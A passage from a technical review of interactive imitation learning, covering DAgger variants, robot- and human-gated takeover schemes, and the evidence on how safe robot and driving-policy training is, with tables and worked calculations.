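A robot can also become unstable under shared control even if the expert and the novice could each keep it stable alone. Lawley, Mattingly and Reed (2013), in *Sensitivity to switching rates in stochastically switched ODEs*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. Two numbers, x and y, measure how far the system is from where it should be, and with one choice of constants the two controllers are:

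- Controller A: dx/dt = −x + 10y, dy/dt = −y
- Controller B: dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −10x − y

Under either controller alone, both errors eventually shrink to zero. But A temporarily turns an error in y into a larger error in x, and B does the reverse. If x = 0 and y = 1 at the start, and A, B and then A again each act for one unit of time, the total error grows from 1 to 3.7, then 13.5, then 49. It grows because each switch happens when the error is large in the direction that the next controller amplifies. If each controller acts for five units instead, the error has time to shrink, and it falls to about a third of its initial size by the end of the first turn.

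Lawley and colleagues proved that random switching between controllers can also make the error grow without limit. For suitable constants, this happens at some intermediate switching rates, although the error vanishes if switching is slow enough or fast enough. They also gave conditions that prevent this growth. For example, it cannot happen if each controller is a "normal" linear system that shrinks the total error at every moment.

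DAgger chooses at random between the expert and the novice at every step, which may count as fast switching if the robot responds slowly. A fast-switching system behaves like the weighted average of its two controllers. *On the stability of planar randomly switched systems* (2012) studies pairs of stable controllers for which some weighted average is unstable, meaning that errors grow. As β falls from 1 to 0, DAgger moves through the whole range of averages, so it could start with a stable expert, end with a stable novice and be unstable in between. Conversely, Lawley and colleagues describe two unstable systems that become stable under fast switching, so good behaviour under shared control does not prove that the novice can control the robot alone.

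Kelly and colleagues cite the general result about switching as a reason to distrust DAgger's shared control, but they did not demonstrate this kind of instability on a robot, and real robots are more complicated than two linear equations. The result therefore shows only that the instability is possible.

Aircraft pilots face a related problem called pilot-induced oscillation, a sustained or uncontrollable swing caused by their own efforts to control the aircraft. It often involves a delay, in which the pilot pulls up, sees no response yet and pulls harder, then has to push down when the aircraft overshoots. Suppose a pilot's correction at each step is 1.2 times the error they see. If they see the current error, it shrinks by four fifths at each step. If they see the error one step late, an initial error of 1 grows into a swing with successive peaks of −1.4, 1.9 and −2.6.

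On 14 September 1999, a Falcon 900B jet went through several such oscillations while descending towards Bucharest, and seven of the 13 people aboard died. In a report for NASA, McRuer (1995) identified the aircraft's dynamics as a key factor in severe cases. Kelly and colleagues add that pilots often respond more strongly when they know that an automatic system is altering their inputs, which brings the two into conflict. These cases support the concern about shared control, but a pilot coupled to a slow-responding aircraft differs from two drivers alternating by coin toss.

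### Labels from an expert who is not driving

The same loss of feedback can also degrade the training data. When the robot carries out only some of a person's commands, the controls seem to lag. On average, the expert's command first takes effect 1.25 steps late with β = 0.44 and four steps late with β = 0.2, which is 0.8 seconds at five decisions per second. Kelly and colleagues argue that people adapt to this apparent lag, so the novice may learn behaviour quite unlike the expert's normal driving. In their simulated driving task, DAgger's collision and road-departure rates became unstable in later rounds, as the novice's share of control grew. They hypothesise that the lag had reduced the quality of the labels, but harder states entering the dataset could have had a similar effect.

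The evidence is better for the case where the expert has no control at all. In the drone flights, Ross and colleagues observed that the pilot often turned the joystick too far when it no longer moved the drone. The pilot also reacted late, because the novice's turns came without warning. To counter this, they displayed a line on the camera image showing roughly where the pilot's command would have taken the drone, and let the pilot label recordings played at a third of normal speed.

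Laskey and colleagues tested the effect of such labelling on ten Berkeley students who were familiar with robotics but not with the algorithms. Each student taught a robot arm to push one of four touching objects at least 10 centimetres away from the others. The students first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, and both policies learned from these. Each student then gave 40 more demonstrations for the human-centric policy and labelled 40 of the novice's attempts for the robot-centric one, in two rounds of 20. They labelled with a mouse while watching the attempts at half speed. The order of the two methods varied between students.

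The human-centric policies succeeded in about 60 per cent of tests and the robot-centric ones in about 40 per cent. To find out why, the researchers asked five of the students to give demonstrations and then label the same movements with the mouse. The correlation between a student's labels and actual commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward movement, so the labels accounted for about 36 and 5 per cent of the variation in the commands. Laskey (2018), in *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics*, explains that people demonstrating a task continually adjust to the effects of their actions. When they can't see those effects, they may badly misjudge the size of a correction without noticing.

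This is direct evidence that people label poorly after the fact, but the students never shared control with the novice, so it does not test the lag that Kelly and colleagues describe. The novice's attempts also led to states that needed more complicated corrections, and it is unclear from the study how much of the 20-point gap came from those states and how much from bad labels.

### The dilemma over β

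Raising β should make training safer and give a human expert more normal control. But it also keeps the robot close to the expert's path, and at β = 1 DAgger becomes behavioural cloning. The table shows both effects for Kelly and colleagues' schedule, over any ten consecutive steps. The table extends the schedule to ten rounds, although their experiment stopped after five.

| Round | β | Chance that the novice acts at least once in ten steps | Chance that the novice acts at all ten |
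|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 80% | 1 in 170 million |
| 2 | 0.72 | 96% | 1 in 370,000 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 99% | 1 in 14,000 |
| 5 | 0.44 | over 99.9% | 1 in 350 |
| 10 | 0.20 | almost 100% | 1 in 9 |

In the first round, the novice will probably act at some point beside the ditch, but it will almost never drive for two seconds without help. The expert therefore sees and can label little of the drift that would build up if the novice drove alone. By the time the novice often drives that long unaided, it is also in control at most dangerous moments.

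How much a high β hurts learning depends on the policy being trained. Laskey and colleagues compared robot-centric and human-centric sampling on 100 random grid worlds with a perfect simulated expert. Robot-centric sampling did better when the policy was too simple to represent the expert's behaviour. With decision trees up to 100 levels deep, which could represent it, the two methods learned equally fast. This suggests that a large network might learn nearly as well even if the expert were in control most of the time. However, random noise sent the robot to the wrong square in about one move in six, so the expert's demonstrations already included some recoveries. Human-centric data would contain fewer recoveries on a robot that moves more predictably.

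Nobody has a formula for choosing β in advance, and Kelly and colleagues doubt that every task has a value that gives both acceptable safety and good learning. Finding one by trial and error on a physical robot takes a lot of labeling. Each of their DAgger runs collected 2,000 labels in each of five rounds, so comparing ten schedules would take 100,000 labels. The search would also be dangerous, because the only way to learn that a schedule gives the novice too much control is to run it.

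## Can the robot tell when to hand control back to the expert?

Several methods test the robot's situation at every step to decide whether the robot or the expert is in control, whereas DAgger decides at random. The rule for deciding is called a gate, and training is robot-gated if a program applies the rule instead of a person.

Menda and colleagues describe an ideal gate as one that lets the novice act only when the robot is unlikely to reach an unsafe state. Imitation learning usually has no model of how the robot and its surroundings behave, so gates can't calculate that likelihood and instead use something easier to measure. Early gates used discrepancy, which is the distance between the novice's proposed action and the expert's, or doubt, which is the novice's uncertainty about its own action.

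### Predicting disagreement

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, proposed a gate based on discrepancy, called SafeDAgger. It treats a state s as safe if

‖π̂(s) − π⋆(s)‖² ≤ τ,

where π̂ is the novice, π⋆ the expert and τ a threshold chosen in advance. Checking this directly would mean asking the expert at every step, which is expensive if the expert is a person. Zhang and Cho therefore trained a second, smaller network to predict whether the inequality holds, using the novice's own internal processing of the camera image. If the prediction is "safe", the novice drives. Otherwise the expert drives, and the program stores the expert's actions as new training data. Both networks train again after each round.

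The test used a racing simulator with 40 other cars on each training track and a rule-based program as the expert. Steering ran from −1 to 1 and τ was 0.0025, so the novice's steering could differ from the expert's by up to 0.05, or 2.5 per cent of the full range. After three rounds, the novice drove perfectly by itself on new tracks, while ordinary DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of examples. Even a novice trained only on the expert's recordings drove perfectly when the gate could hand control to the expert, which then drove 7 per cent of the time on empty roads and 11 per cent in traffic.

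Zhang and Cho conclude that SafeDAgger lets a policy learn "without any catastrophic experience". But their figures come from test drives, and they don't report how many crashes occurred while the novice was collecting data. They compared the novice with the expert only on steering. A novice heading for a stationary car without braking would therefore count as safe if the expert would also have steered straight ahead.

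It is also unclear how reliable the predictor is in new states. Zhang and Cho argue that its task is easier than the novice's, since it may only need to tell a crowded road from an empty one, and that it has some training data of its own. But those data come from the expert's driving and from states that earlier versions of the gate flagged, so in a state unlike any of these, the predictor has little more relevant data than the novice.

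SafeDAgger keeps much of DAgger's final-policy guarantee if τ rises gradually during training. Once τ exceeds every possible discrepancy, the method is simply DAgger with β = 0, and the novice is always in control. The theoretical argument thus relies on phasing out the gate. (In the experiments τ stayed fixed, and the expert's share of the driving fell anyway as the novice improved.)

### Measuring doubt

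Menda and colleagues consider a fixed discrepancy limit τ too strict in some places and too lax in others, because the same error matters more near danger. This problem remains even if the program knows the expert's action exactly. They proposed taking the novice's uncertainty into account as well.

Their DropoutDAgger runs the novice's network N times on the same observation, each time with a different random set of its units switched off (a technique known as dropout). This gives N proposed actions. The novice acts, using their mean, only if

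(number of proposals within τ of the expert's action) / N ≥ p.

The proposals are similar in familiar states but vary widely in unfamiliar ones, so the novice fails the test in an unfamiliar state even if the mean proposal is close to the expert's action.

Menda and colleagues tried this on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot from their coin-toss experiment, with τ = 0.3 and p = 0.6. They chose these thresholds by trying many combinations in the simulator. The expert and novice together earned as much reward as the expert alone, with or without noise in the novice's observations. This was not true with a gate that used discrepancy alone. In a second task, a simulated car had to leave a room 100 metres wide through a 20-metre exit. The expert knew the car's exact position, while the novice had only very noisy distance readings. Both gates were safe here, but the novice learned more with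 DropoutDAgger.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, replaced dropout with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data. The mean of their outputs, ā, is the novice's action, and the variance, σ², measures its doubt. The novice acts only if it passes two tests:

‖ā − π⋆(s)‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ.

The doubt test uses familiarity as a proxy for safety. It assumes that experts keep a margin from danger, so most of the states they visit are at a safe distance from failure, and a state unlike these is more likely to be close to failure. It also assumes that networks trained on the same data tend to produce similar outputs where they have data and different outputs elsewhere, so high variance indicates an unfamiliar state, and hence a risky one.

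EnsembleDAgger and DropoutDAgger compare the novice's output with the expert's actual action, so the expert must propose an action even while the novice is in control. This is easy for an expert program, but it would keep a human expert busy throughout.

### The pendulum and HalfCheetah experiments

Menda and colleagues first compared the two tests, each used alone, on a simulated pendulum. Its state is just an angle and a speed, so they could map exactly where each test let the novice act. The expert was a formula for the torque that brings the pendulum to rest at a target position. The torque had a limit, so even the expert could not bring the pendulum back from some states, and reaching one of these counted as a failure.

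For a fair comparison, they adjusted χ and τ before every round so that both tests let the novice act in the same fraction of all states, which grew as training went on. The doubt test permitted states close to those the expert had already labelled. The novice carried the pendulum to the edge of this region, where the expert took over, and no run entered a dangerous region. The discrepancy test permitted states scattered over the whole state space, including some in dangerous regions where the novice had learned nothing and agreed with the expert by chance. Near labelled states, it often kept the novice from straying far enough to learn anything new. After three rounds, the novice trained with the doubt test could bring the pendulum to rest from a much larger set of starting states.

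Nobody could readjust thresholds like this on a complicated robot, so a second experiment kept them fixed. Training lasted six rounds, and Menda and colleagues repeated it 30 times. The doubt test with χ = 0.001 led to no failures. The discrepancy test led to some failures at both τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05. The stricter setting, τ = 0.05, led to fewer failures but slowed learning. This time the discrepancy test let the novice act in many times more states than the doubt test did, so the difference in failures may partly reflect how much control the novice had. Thirty repetitions are also few. If they were independent, and the true failure rate were nearly 10 per cent per training run, a set of 30 would still have no failures about one time in 20.

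On HalfCheetah, the novice was an ensemble of five networks, trained over seven rounds that each added one run of 100 steps. Menda and colleagues tried five values of χ, five of τ and five pairs of the two, with 100 repetitions per setting. They measured how well the novice ran alone and how well the expert and novice ran together, and summed each score over the seven rounds. Looser thresholds generally improved the novice and lowered the joint score. For the same loss in joint score, the doubt test produced a better novice than the other test did. Using both tests always raised the joint score, as expected of a stricter gate, but produced a slightly better novice than doubt alone in only one of the five pairs.

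The HalfCheetah experiment again used reward as a proxy for safety, and only the pendulum experiment counted irrecoverable errors. The pendulum system has two state variables and an expert that deliberately stays away from danger, both of which favour a test of familiarity.

### When should the novice get control back?

SafeDAgger applies the same threshold in both directions, so control can pass back and forth every few steps. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, were mainly concerned about the cost to the human expert, who has to stop other work and take in the situation each time. If one change of control takes as long as L actions, ten interventions of two actions each cost 20L + 20 units of time, while two interventions of ten actions cost only 4L + 20. Their gate has two thresholds, with τ_low below τ_high:

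- While the novice drives: switch to the expert if the predicted discrepancy is above τ_high.
- While the expert drives: switch to the novice if the actual discrepancy is below τ_low.

The program can measure the actual discrepancy at this stage because the expert is supplying actions. In three simulated tasks, LazyDAgger needed 60 per cent fewer changes of control than SafeDAgger. With a real two-armed robot handling fabric, it again needed 60 per cent fewer, and its success rate after training was 60 per cent higher.

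Longer turns should also reduce the risk of instability from rapid switching between controllers. However, LazyDAgger adds random noise to the expert's actions to make the training data more varied, which makes the expert's corrections less precise when the program predicts trouble. LazyDAgger also assumes that the robot can pause while the human takes over, which is usually possible for an arm folding cloth but not for a car at 100 km/h or a drone in a forest.

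### Familiar states that are dangerous

The assumption that familiar states are safe fails wherever a task requires the expert to go close to danger. Menda and colleagues call these places bottlenecks and leave them to future work. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot moving a fork towards a person's mouth. Every demonstration includes this movement, so the networks predict similar actions and their estimated uncertainty is low, even though there is very little room for error. A limit on discrepancy doesn't solve the problem either, because a small deviation that is dangerous near the mouth is harmless over the table.

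ThriftyDAgger therefore combines a test of novelty, again the variance of an ensemble, with an estimate of risk:

- Switch to the expert if novelty(s) > δ or risk(s) > ρ.
- Switch back if the actual discrepancy and the risk are both below stricter limits.

Risk is 1 minus the estimated probability that the novice will complete the task from its present state, with later success counting slightly less. A separate network learns this probability from the outcomes of earlier attempts. The user chooses a budget, such as asking for help at 1 per cent of steps, and the program sets the limits δ and ρ so that 1 per cent of the states the novice has visited exceed each one.

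Hoque and colleagues compared several gates on a simulated task in which an arm picks up a ring and places it over a peg. Training ran for 10,000 steps, and an attempt failed if it took more than 175 steps. The last column of the table shows how often the novice succeeded without help after training.

| Gate | Times the human took over | Steps under human control | Successful attempts during training | Success alone afterwards |
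|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 15% | 48 of 73 (66%) | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 10% | 37 of 67 (55%) | 48% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 42% | 76 of 86 (88%) | 73% |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty test only | 87 | 9% | 72 of 81 (89%) | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk test only | 60 | 26% | 62 of 80 (78%) | 49% |
| A human decides | 124 | 17% | 83 of 83 (100%) | 57% |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best novice, but its risk test did not make training itself more successful. With the novelty test alone, 89 per cent of training attempts succeeded, compared with 88 per cent with both tests, and the human had control for less than a quarter as long. Only the method in which a person watched the robot and decided when to take over had no failed attempts. The failures were unfinished tasks, not accidents, and the simulator waited for the human's commands, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly each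 gate would respond to a real hazard.

The person's advantage may depend on having only one robot to watch. When ten volunteers each supervised three simulated robots, they averaged 9.2 completed tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 when they had to decide for themselves when to step in.

Estimating risk introduces risks of its own, because the program ran the novice without help for ten attempts after every 2,000 steps to obtain outcomes for the risk network. The budget also limits the human's workload rather than the danger, since it flags roughly the riskiest 1 per cent of states whether the novice is nearly perfect or reckless. More generally, Gao and colleagues point out that fewer interventions may save money, but withholding necessary help can undermine safety.

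### Confident mistakes and arbitrary thresholds

Doubt also gives no warning when the novice is wrong but certain. Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash (2023), in *DADAgger*, used disagreement between dropout samples to choose which states the expert should label, while the novice drove throughout. In one experiment with a simulated racing car, the novice started with no training data, and 30 of the 50 rounds ended in similar failures. Haridas and colleagues suspect that the samples sometimes agreed on the same wrong action, so the program requested no labels for those states and the novice repeated the mistake. In a gate based on doubt alone, such agreement would leave the novice in control. EnsembleDAgger's discrepancy test could catch the error, but only because the expert proposes an action at every step.

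Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, tested an uncertainty-based gate with human experts. Twelve people shared control of a simulated car with a novice, which handed over control when its uncertainty, summed over a short period, passed a threshold. Collisions, driving on the kerb and crossing into the opposite lane counted as infractions. The infraction rate during data collection was 13.8 per cent, compared with 20.1 per cent when the novice had control at a random 40 per cent of steps and 19.5 per cent when people drove with random disturbances to the steering. Uncertainty was therefore a useful signal, but the infraction rate was less than a third lower than in either comparison.

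All these gates need thresholds, and Menda and colleagues offered no method for choosing theirs. *HG-DAgger* later learned its doubt threshold from the moments when a human took over. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (2024) set EnsembleDAgger's thresholds as multiples of the average doubt and discrepancy on the training data. It used a doubt multiple of 1.5 for a racing car, 0.5 for a maze and 0 for HalfCheetah, so a setting that suits one robot may be wrong for another. Finding the right setting takes trial runs, which are dangerous for the same reason as a search for β.

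### Thresholds that adjust during training

More recent gates change their behaviour in response to feedback. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, introduced ConformalDAgger, which borrows from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods for putting reliable error margins around a model's predictions. The program places an interval of half-width q around the novice's action. Whenever the expert supplies an action, it updates

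q ← q + (γ/p)(miss − α).

Here "miss" is 1 if the expert's action lies outside the interval and 0 if it lies inside, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of getting an action from the expert at that moment. For α = 0.1, each miss widens the interval nine times as much as each hit narrows it, so the width settles where about one in ten of the expert's actions falls outside. The robot asks for help when the interval becomes too wide.

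In simulation, a robot arm learned to move a cup to a goal, and after five episodes the expert began to prefer a different goal. The expert's share of control rose at once from about 20 to 60 per cent with ConformalDAgger, but only to about 30 per cent with EnsembleDAgger. Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast when a real arm was learning to wipe a whiteboard and the human operator changed from straight strokes to zigzags. When the expert's behaviour stayed the same, the methods performed about equally well, even if the robot started from a new position. ConformalDAgger helps when the expert changes strategy, but these experiments show little benefit for the original problem, in which a novice strays from what a consistent expert has demonstrated.

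The method comes with a proof that the share of expert actions falling outside the interval approaches α in the long run. Zhao and colleagues note that real deployments are finite, so this limit may be of little help in any one of them. The proof also doesn't cover how often the robot has an accident. Zhao and colleagues still tuned by hand the interval width at which the robot asks for help.

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) compared the novice's uncertainty in a driving simulator with the moments when an expert would intervene, and found that the two did not match well. They argue that a fixed threshold can't adapt as the novice improves. Their gate instead learns to imitate the expert's decisions to intervene, so nobody has to watch continuously. This gate should suit bottlenecks better than a test of familiarity,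 because a good supervisor is careful there too. But it can only be as good as its examples, so it may also learn the supervisor's oversights.

### Watching the task instead of the policy

By 2026, many robots ran on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some newer detectors estimate whether such a model is about to fail using only that one model. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) tested two of them in *Reward-DAgger*. SAFE-LSTM learns from recorded rollouts to compute a failure score from the model's internal features. logpZO learns what normal observations look like and scores new ones by their distance from normal, so it is again a test of familiarity.

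Li and colleagues object that learned failure detectors need recordings of failures, and collecting those may be unacceptable on a dangerous task. Scores tied to one version of the policy also go out of date when the novice is retrained. To keep SAFE-LSTM and logpZO up to date in their comparison, they had to collect 50 extra rollouts from each new novice.

Their own gate ignores the policy and watches the task. A separate pretrained model, Robometer-4B, looks at the camera images and the instruction and estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate calls the expert if either of two conditions holds:

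- Progress has fallen almost steadily over the last 75 steps, with a drop of at least 0.05.
- Progress has shown no upward trend over the last 225 steps.

The first condition detects events such as a dropped object, and the second detects a stuck robot, such as one that keeps missing its grasp. The program measures the trend by calculating the rank correlation between progress and time, which is +1 for a steady rise and −1 for a steady fall. The correlation must be below −0.9 for the first condition and below 0 for the second.

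On four simulated tasks with 150 rollouts each, the gate reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96, the highest of the six methods on every task. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes that don't. At an accuracy of 0.95, alarms came on average 30 to 45 per cent of the way through the time allowed. Settings tuned on several tasks together usually carried over to new ones, with changes in accuracy of about a percentage point, but in one case accuracy fell by 11 points.

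Li and colleagues then used the same settings on a real robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model. Two rounds of corrections raised its unaided success rate from 65 to 80 per cent at stacking blocks, from 20 to 40 at putting a marker in a cup, from 35 to 45 at moving bread from a toaster, and from 75 to 90 at emptying a basket. Each figure comes from 20 rollouts, so a single rollout changes the rate by 5 percentage points. ThriftyDAgger did slightly better on the bread task, at 50 per cent, and worse on the other three.

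Li and colleagues say that the gate rarely interrupted successful rollouts, but their scores for the real robot suggest otherwise. They report a "return on human effort", which is the success rate with help available divided by the sum of 1 and the share of rollouts with an alarm. Before any corrections, the score for the basket task was 0.588. Fifteen of the 20 rollouts succeeded unaided, so this score is possible only if all 20 succeeded with help available and 14 raised an alarm. Only five rollouts needed help, so at least nine alarms were false. After two rounds, the same calculation gives six alarms for two failures. ThriftyDAgger's gate was worse, with 18 alarms in the first 20 rollouts.

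Missed failures were less common on the basket task than on some others. In the last round of block stacking, the novice failed four times, and the score of 0.643 implies that in two of them the gate gave no alarm in time for recovery. The successes with help are partly hypothetical, because a person judged whether an expert could have recovered from the state at the time of the alarm.

Li and colleagues call their gate reactive because it alerts the expert only after there is evidence of a failure. A robot may keep missing its grasp for several seconds before the alert. That does little harm when the object is a block, but they say it limits the method in high-risk settings or where failures are hard to recover from. They suggest adding a model that predicts the outcome of an action before the robot carries it out.

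### Why a good alarm is not a guarantee

None of these gates has a proven bound on the number of failures during training. SafeDAgger's argument and a similar one by Cui and colleagues carry over only DAgger's guarantee about the final policy, and ConformalDAgger's theorem covers only the long-run accuracy of an interval.

Measured accuracy is a poor substitute for such a bound. A balanced accuracy of 0.96 could mean, for example, that the gate misses 4 per cent of failures. If the novice fails in half of 1,000 rollouts, the gate would then miss 20 of the 500 failures. This estimate also assumes that the next novice will fail in the same ways as the one tested, although retraining is meant to change how the novice behaves.

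A safety bound would need two further assumptions. The gate's signal would have to limit the danger in every state the novice can reach, including states that nobody has recorded. The expert would also have to be able to rescue the robot from any state in which the gate hands over control. TubeDAgger is an attempt to link the signal to danger through a model of the robot's dynamics, and some theoretical algorithms have proven bounds that depend on when they query the expert. Measuring familiarity alone can't ensure that the second assumption holds, because a car may enter an unfamiliar state, and trigger the alarm, when it is already too late to brake.

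## Can a human supervisor keep training safe by taking over?

Hoque and colleagues compared several gates, and only the one operated by a person had no failed training attempts. Kelly and colleagues built HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) around such a gate. The expert alone decides when to take over and when to hand back control, so safety during training depends on how reliably the expert notices trouble and how quickly they act.

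### How HG-DAgger works

The first novice is a behavioural clone, trained on ordinary demonstrations. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The novice drives while the expert watches.
2. When the expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe state, they take the controls.
3. The expert keeps full control until the car is back in a safe and stable position, then hands it back.
4. The program records the expert's actions during these takeovers, and nothing while the novice drives.
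5. At the moment of each takeover, the program also notes the novice's doubt.
6. After several rollouts, the novice trains again on all the data so far.

Unlike in DAgger, the expert supplies labels only while driving and feels how the car responds to each command. The labels should therefore be free of the errors people make when they can't see the effects of their actions.

Doubt is measured as the disagreement within an ensemble of networks, as in EnsembleDAgger. After training, the program sets a threshold by averaging the last quarter of the doubt values recorded when the expert took over. If the expert took over 40 times, it averages the last ten values, because the novices in those takeovers were most like the finished one. The threshold did not affect who drove during training. Kelly and colleagues used it afterwards to estimate where the trained policy was risky, and they suggest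 that a future system could use it to decide when to hand control to a more cautious program.

They checked the threshold in simulation by starting the trained novice in states on either side of it. From states with doubt below the threshold, the novice had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre. From states above it, the figures were 7.5 and 12.1. So the moments when a person chose to take over contained useful information about risk.

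### The test-car experiment

The task was again to weave between stationary vehicles, about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. All the methods started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 labels, and added five rounds of 2,000 labels each, except that HG-DAgger's last round produced fewer because the novice no longer needed much help. In simulation, HG-DAgger's collision and road-departure rates fell faster and more steadily than those of DAgger or behavioural cloning.

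Kelly and colleagues then repeated the training on a real car. The obstacles existed only in software. One person, who could see them, acted as the expert with an extra steering wheel and pedals, while a separate safety driver monitored the car throughout. On five obstacle layouts, the trained policies had the following failures:

| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |
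| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 |

The reported rates imply that the DAgger and cloning policies each drove only about a kilometre. A policy that averages one collision per kilometre has a 37 per cent chance of covering a kilometre without one, so the difference between 0 and 1 collisions could easily be luck. Kelly and colleagues say that the vehicle data are too limited for statistical significance.

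The table also covers only trained policies. Kelly and colleagues don't report how many collisions or road departures occurred during the training rounds, when the novices drove worse. The experiment therefore supports the claim that takeovers produce good labels, but it doesn't test whether they keep training safe. On the real car, the safety driver could have prevented an accident under any of the three methods.

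### Counting collisions during training

Later studies of "copilot" driving did count collisions during training. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduced HACO, in which a person supervises a simulated car with their hands on a steering wheel. HACO uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to high scores, and it derives those scores from the human's takeovers. Whenever the human overrides the novice, the program raises its estimated score for the human's action and lowers its estimated score for the novice's. It gradually spreads these estimates to earlier states.

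Training also penalizes the novice for causing a takeover. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty, the novice learned to drive straight at the edge of the road. This forced the human to take over, and the novice had learned to assign high value to the actions the human then took.

In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a successor called H-DSAC, which also estimates how much the outcome of each action may vary. Both studies used the simulator MetaDrive with real people as supervisors, and both counted collisions with vehicles and obstacles. The table also includes IWR, which resembles HG-DAgger but gives more weight to data from takeovers, and PVP, which is closely related to HACO. The remaining two methods, SAC and PPO, are standard reinforcement-learning methods and were trained without a supervisor.

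| Study | Method | Steps | Collisions in training | Collisions per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO, 2022 | HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 |
| | HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 0.8 |
| | IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 1.5 |
| | SAC | 1 million | 2,768 | 2.8 |
| | PPO | 1 million | 24,340 | 24.3 |
| H-DSAC, 2025 | Human driving alone | 50,000 | 23 | 0.5 |
| | H-DSAC | 50,000 | 32 | 0.6 |
| | PVP | 50,000 | 34 | 0.7 |
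| | IWR | 50,000 | 49 | 1.0 |
| | HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 56 | 1.1 |
| | SAC | 1 million | 7,940 | 7.9 |

HACO had about 90 times fewer collisions than SAC, but much of the difference comes from training for 30,000 steps instead of a million. SAC's collision rate per step was less than three times HACO's. The total is the relevant measure for someone who wants a trained car, but it overstates how well the supervisor protected the car from one moment to the next.

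The ranking of the human-supervised methods is less certain. In the 2022 study, HG-DAgger and IWR began with 30,000 steps of purely human driving, so the novice took part in only the last 20,000. If all 38 of HG-DAgger's collisions happened in that part, its rate was 1.9 per 1,000 steps, nearly twice HACO's. HG-DAgger and IWR were also run only once each. HG-DAgger's collision count differs by 18 between the two studies, more than the gap of 8 between HG-DAgger and HACO in the 2022 study.

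Even with a human supervising, HACO's car hit something 30 times in about 50 minutes of training. Some of these collisions may have been the human's fault, since the person driving alone in the later study had 23 collisions. People may also take more risks in a simulator than they would in a real car.

Li, Wang and colleagues later trained a real vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University, with a driver who could take over at any time. The policy started untrained, and its driving was highly random for the first 10,000 steps. Takeovers became less frequent, increased again at about 50,000 steps when the vehicle met more pedestrians, cyclists and traffic, and then declined. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could finish its route unaided. The paper plots the takeover rate but doesn't state how many collisions or near misses occurred, so it shows that such training is feasible, but not how safe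 it was.

The HACO paper also contains a proof about safety during training, which applies to any novice, however poor. Suppose that at each step the human's own action is unsafe with probability at most ε, and that an unsafe action by the novice gets past the human with probability at most κ. The expected number of failures, with later ones counting for less, is then at most

(ε + κ)/(1 − γ),

plus a term that grows with ε and with the range of actions the human tolerates. The discount factor γ was 0.99 in the experiments, so the sum covers roughly the next 100 steps. If the human drives perfectly (ε = 0) but lets an unsafe action through at 1 per cent of steps, the bound is one failure. That is no more than simple multiplication would suggest, so nearly all of the guarantee rests on the assumption about the human. The limit on ε must also hold in every state, which rules out any state where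 a crash is already inevitable. In effect, the proof assumes that the supervisor is never too late.

### How late is a takeover?

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop, and every second of delay adds 15 metres. The table shows what happens if an obstacle is 30 metres ahead when the car first needs to brake.

| Delay before braking | Distance needed to stop | Speed at the obstacle |
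|---|---|---|
| None | 19 m | The car stops in time |
| 0.83 seconds | 31 m | 14 km/h |
| 1 second | 34 m | 24 km/h |
| 2.72 seconds | 60 m | 54 km/h |

The delays of 0.83 and 2.72 seconds are averages from studies of automated driving. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed reports from companies testing cars on Californian roads. Trained test drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds to take control after the car signalled a fault. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed a wider range of research, including an analysis of 520 cases with an average of 2.72 seconds. Averages for individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Response times typically have a long tail, so a safety margin based on the average would be too short for many drivers.

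A driver who takes over also needs time to regain control of the car. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers needed an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control.

These measurements start from an alert, but HG-DAgger doesn't give one, so the supervisor must first notice the problem. This adds to the delay, although someone already watching the road should respond faster than a driver who was doing something else. Drivers approaching a stationary car also know whether they are about to brake, while a supervisor has to wait to see whether the novice will. By the time it has clearly failed to brake, some of the available distance is gone. Taking over earlier would be safer, but it would also interrupt many manoeuvres that the novice would have completed correctly.

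Even so, trained supervisors can prevent accidents. Google reported 69 cases in which its test drivers took over for safety reasons without an alert, and its simulations indicated that 13 would otherwise have ended in collisions. Dixit and colleagues note that self-driving cars were not at fault in any of the accidents reported between September 2014 and November 2015. Google's cars drove more than 420,000 miles between those dates, so its test drivers were supervising a far more capable system than a novice in its second round of training. In February 2016, however, a Google car in self-driving mode caused a minor collision after incorrectly predicting that another vehicle would give way.

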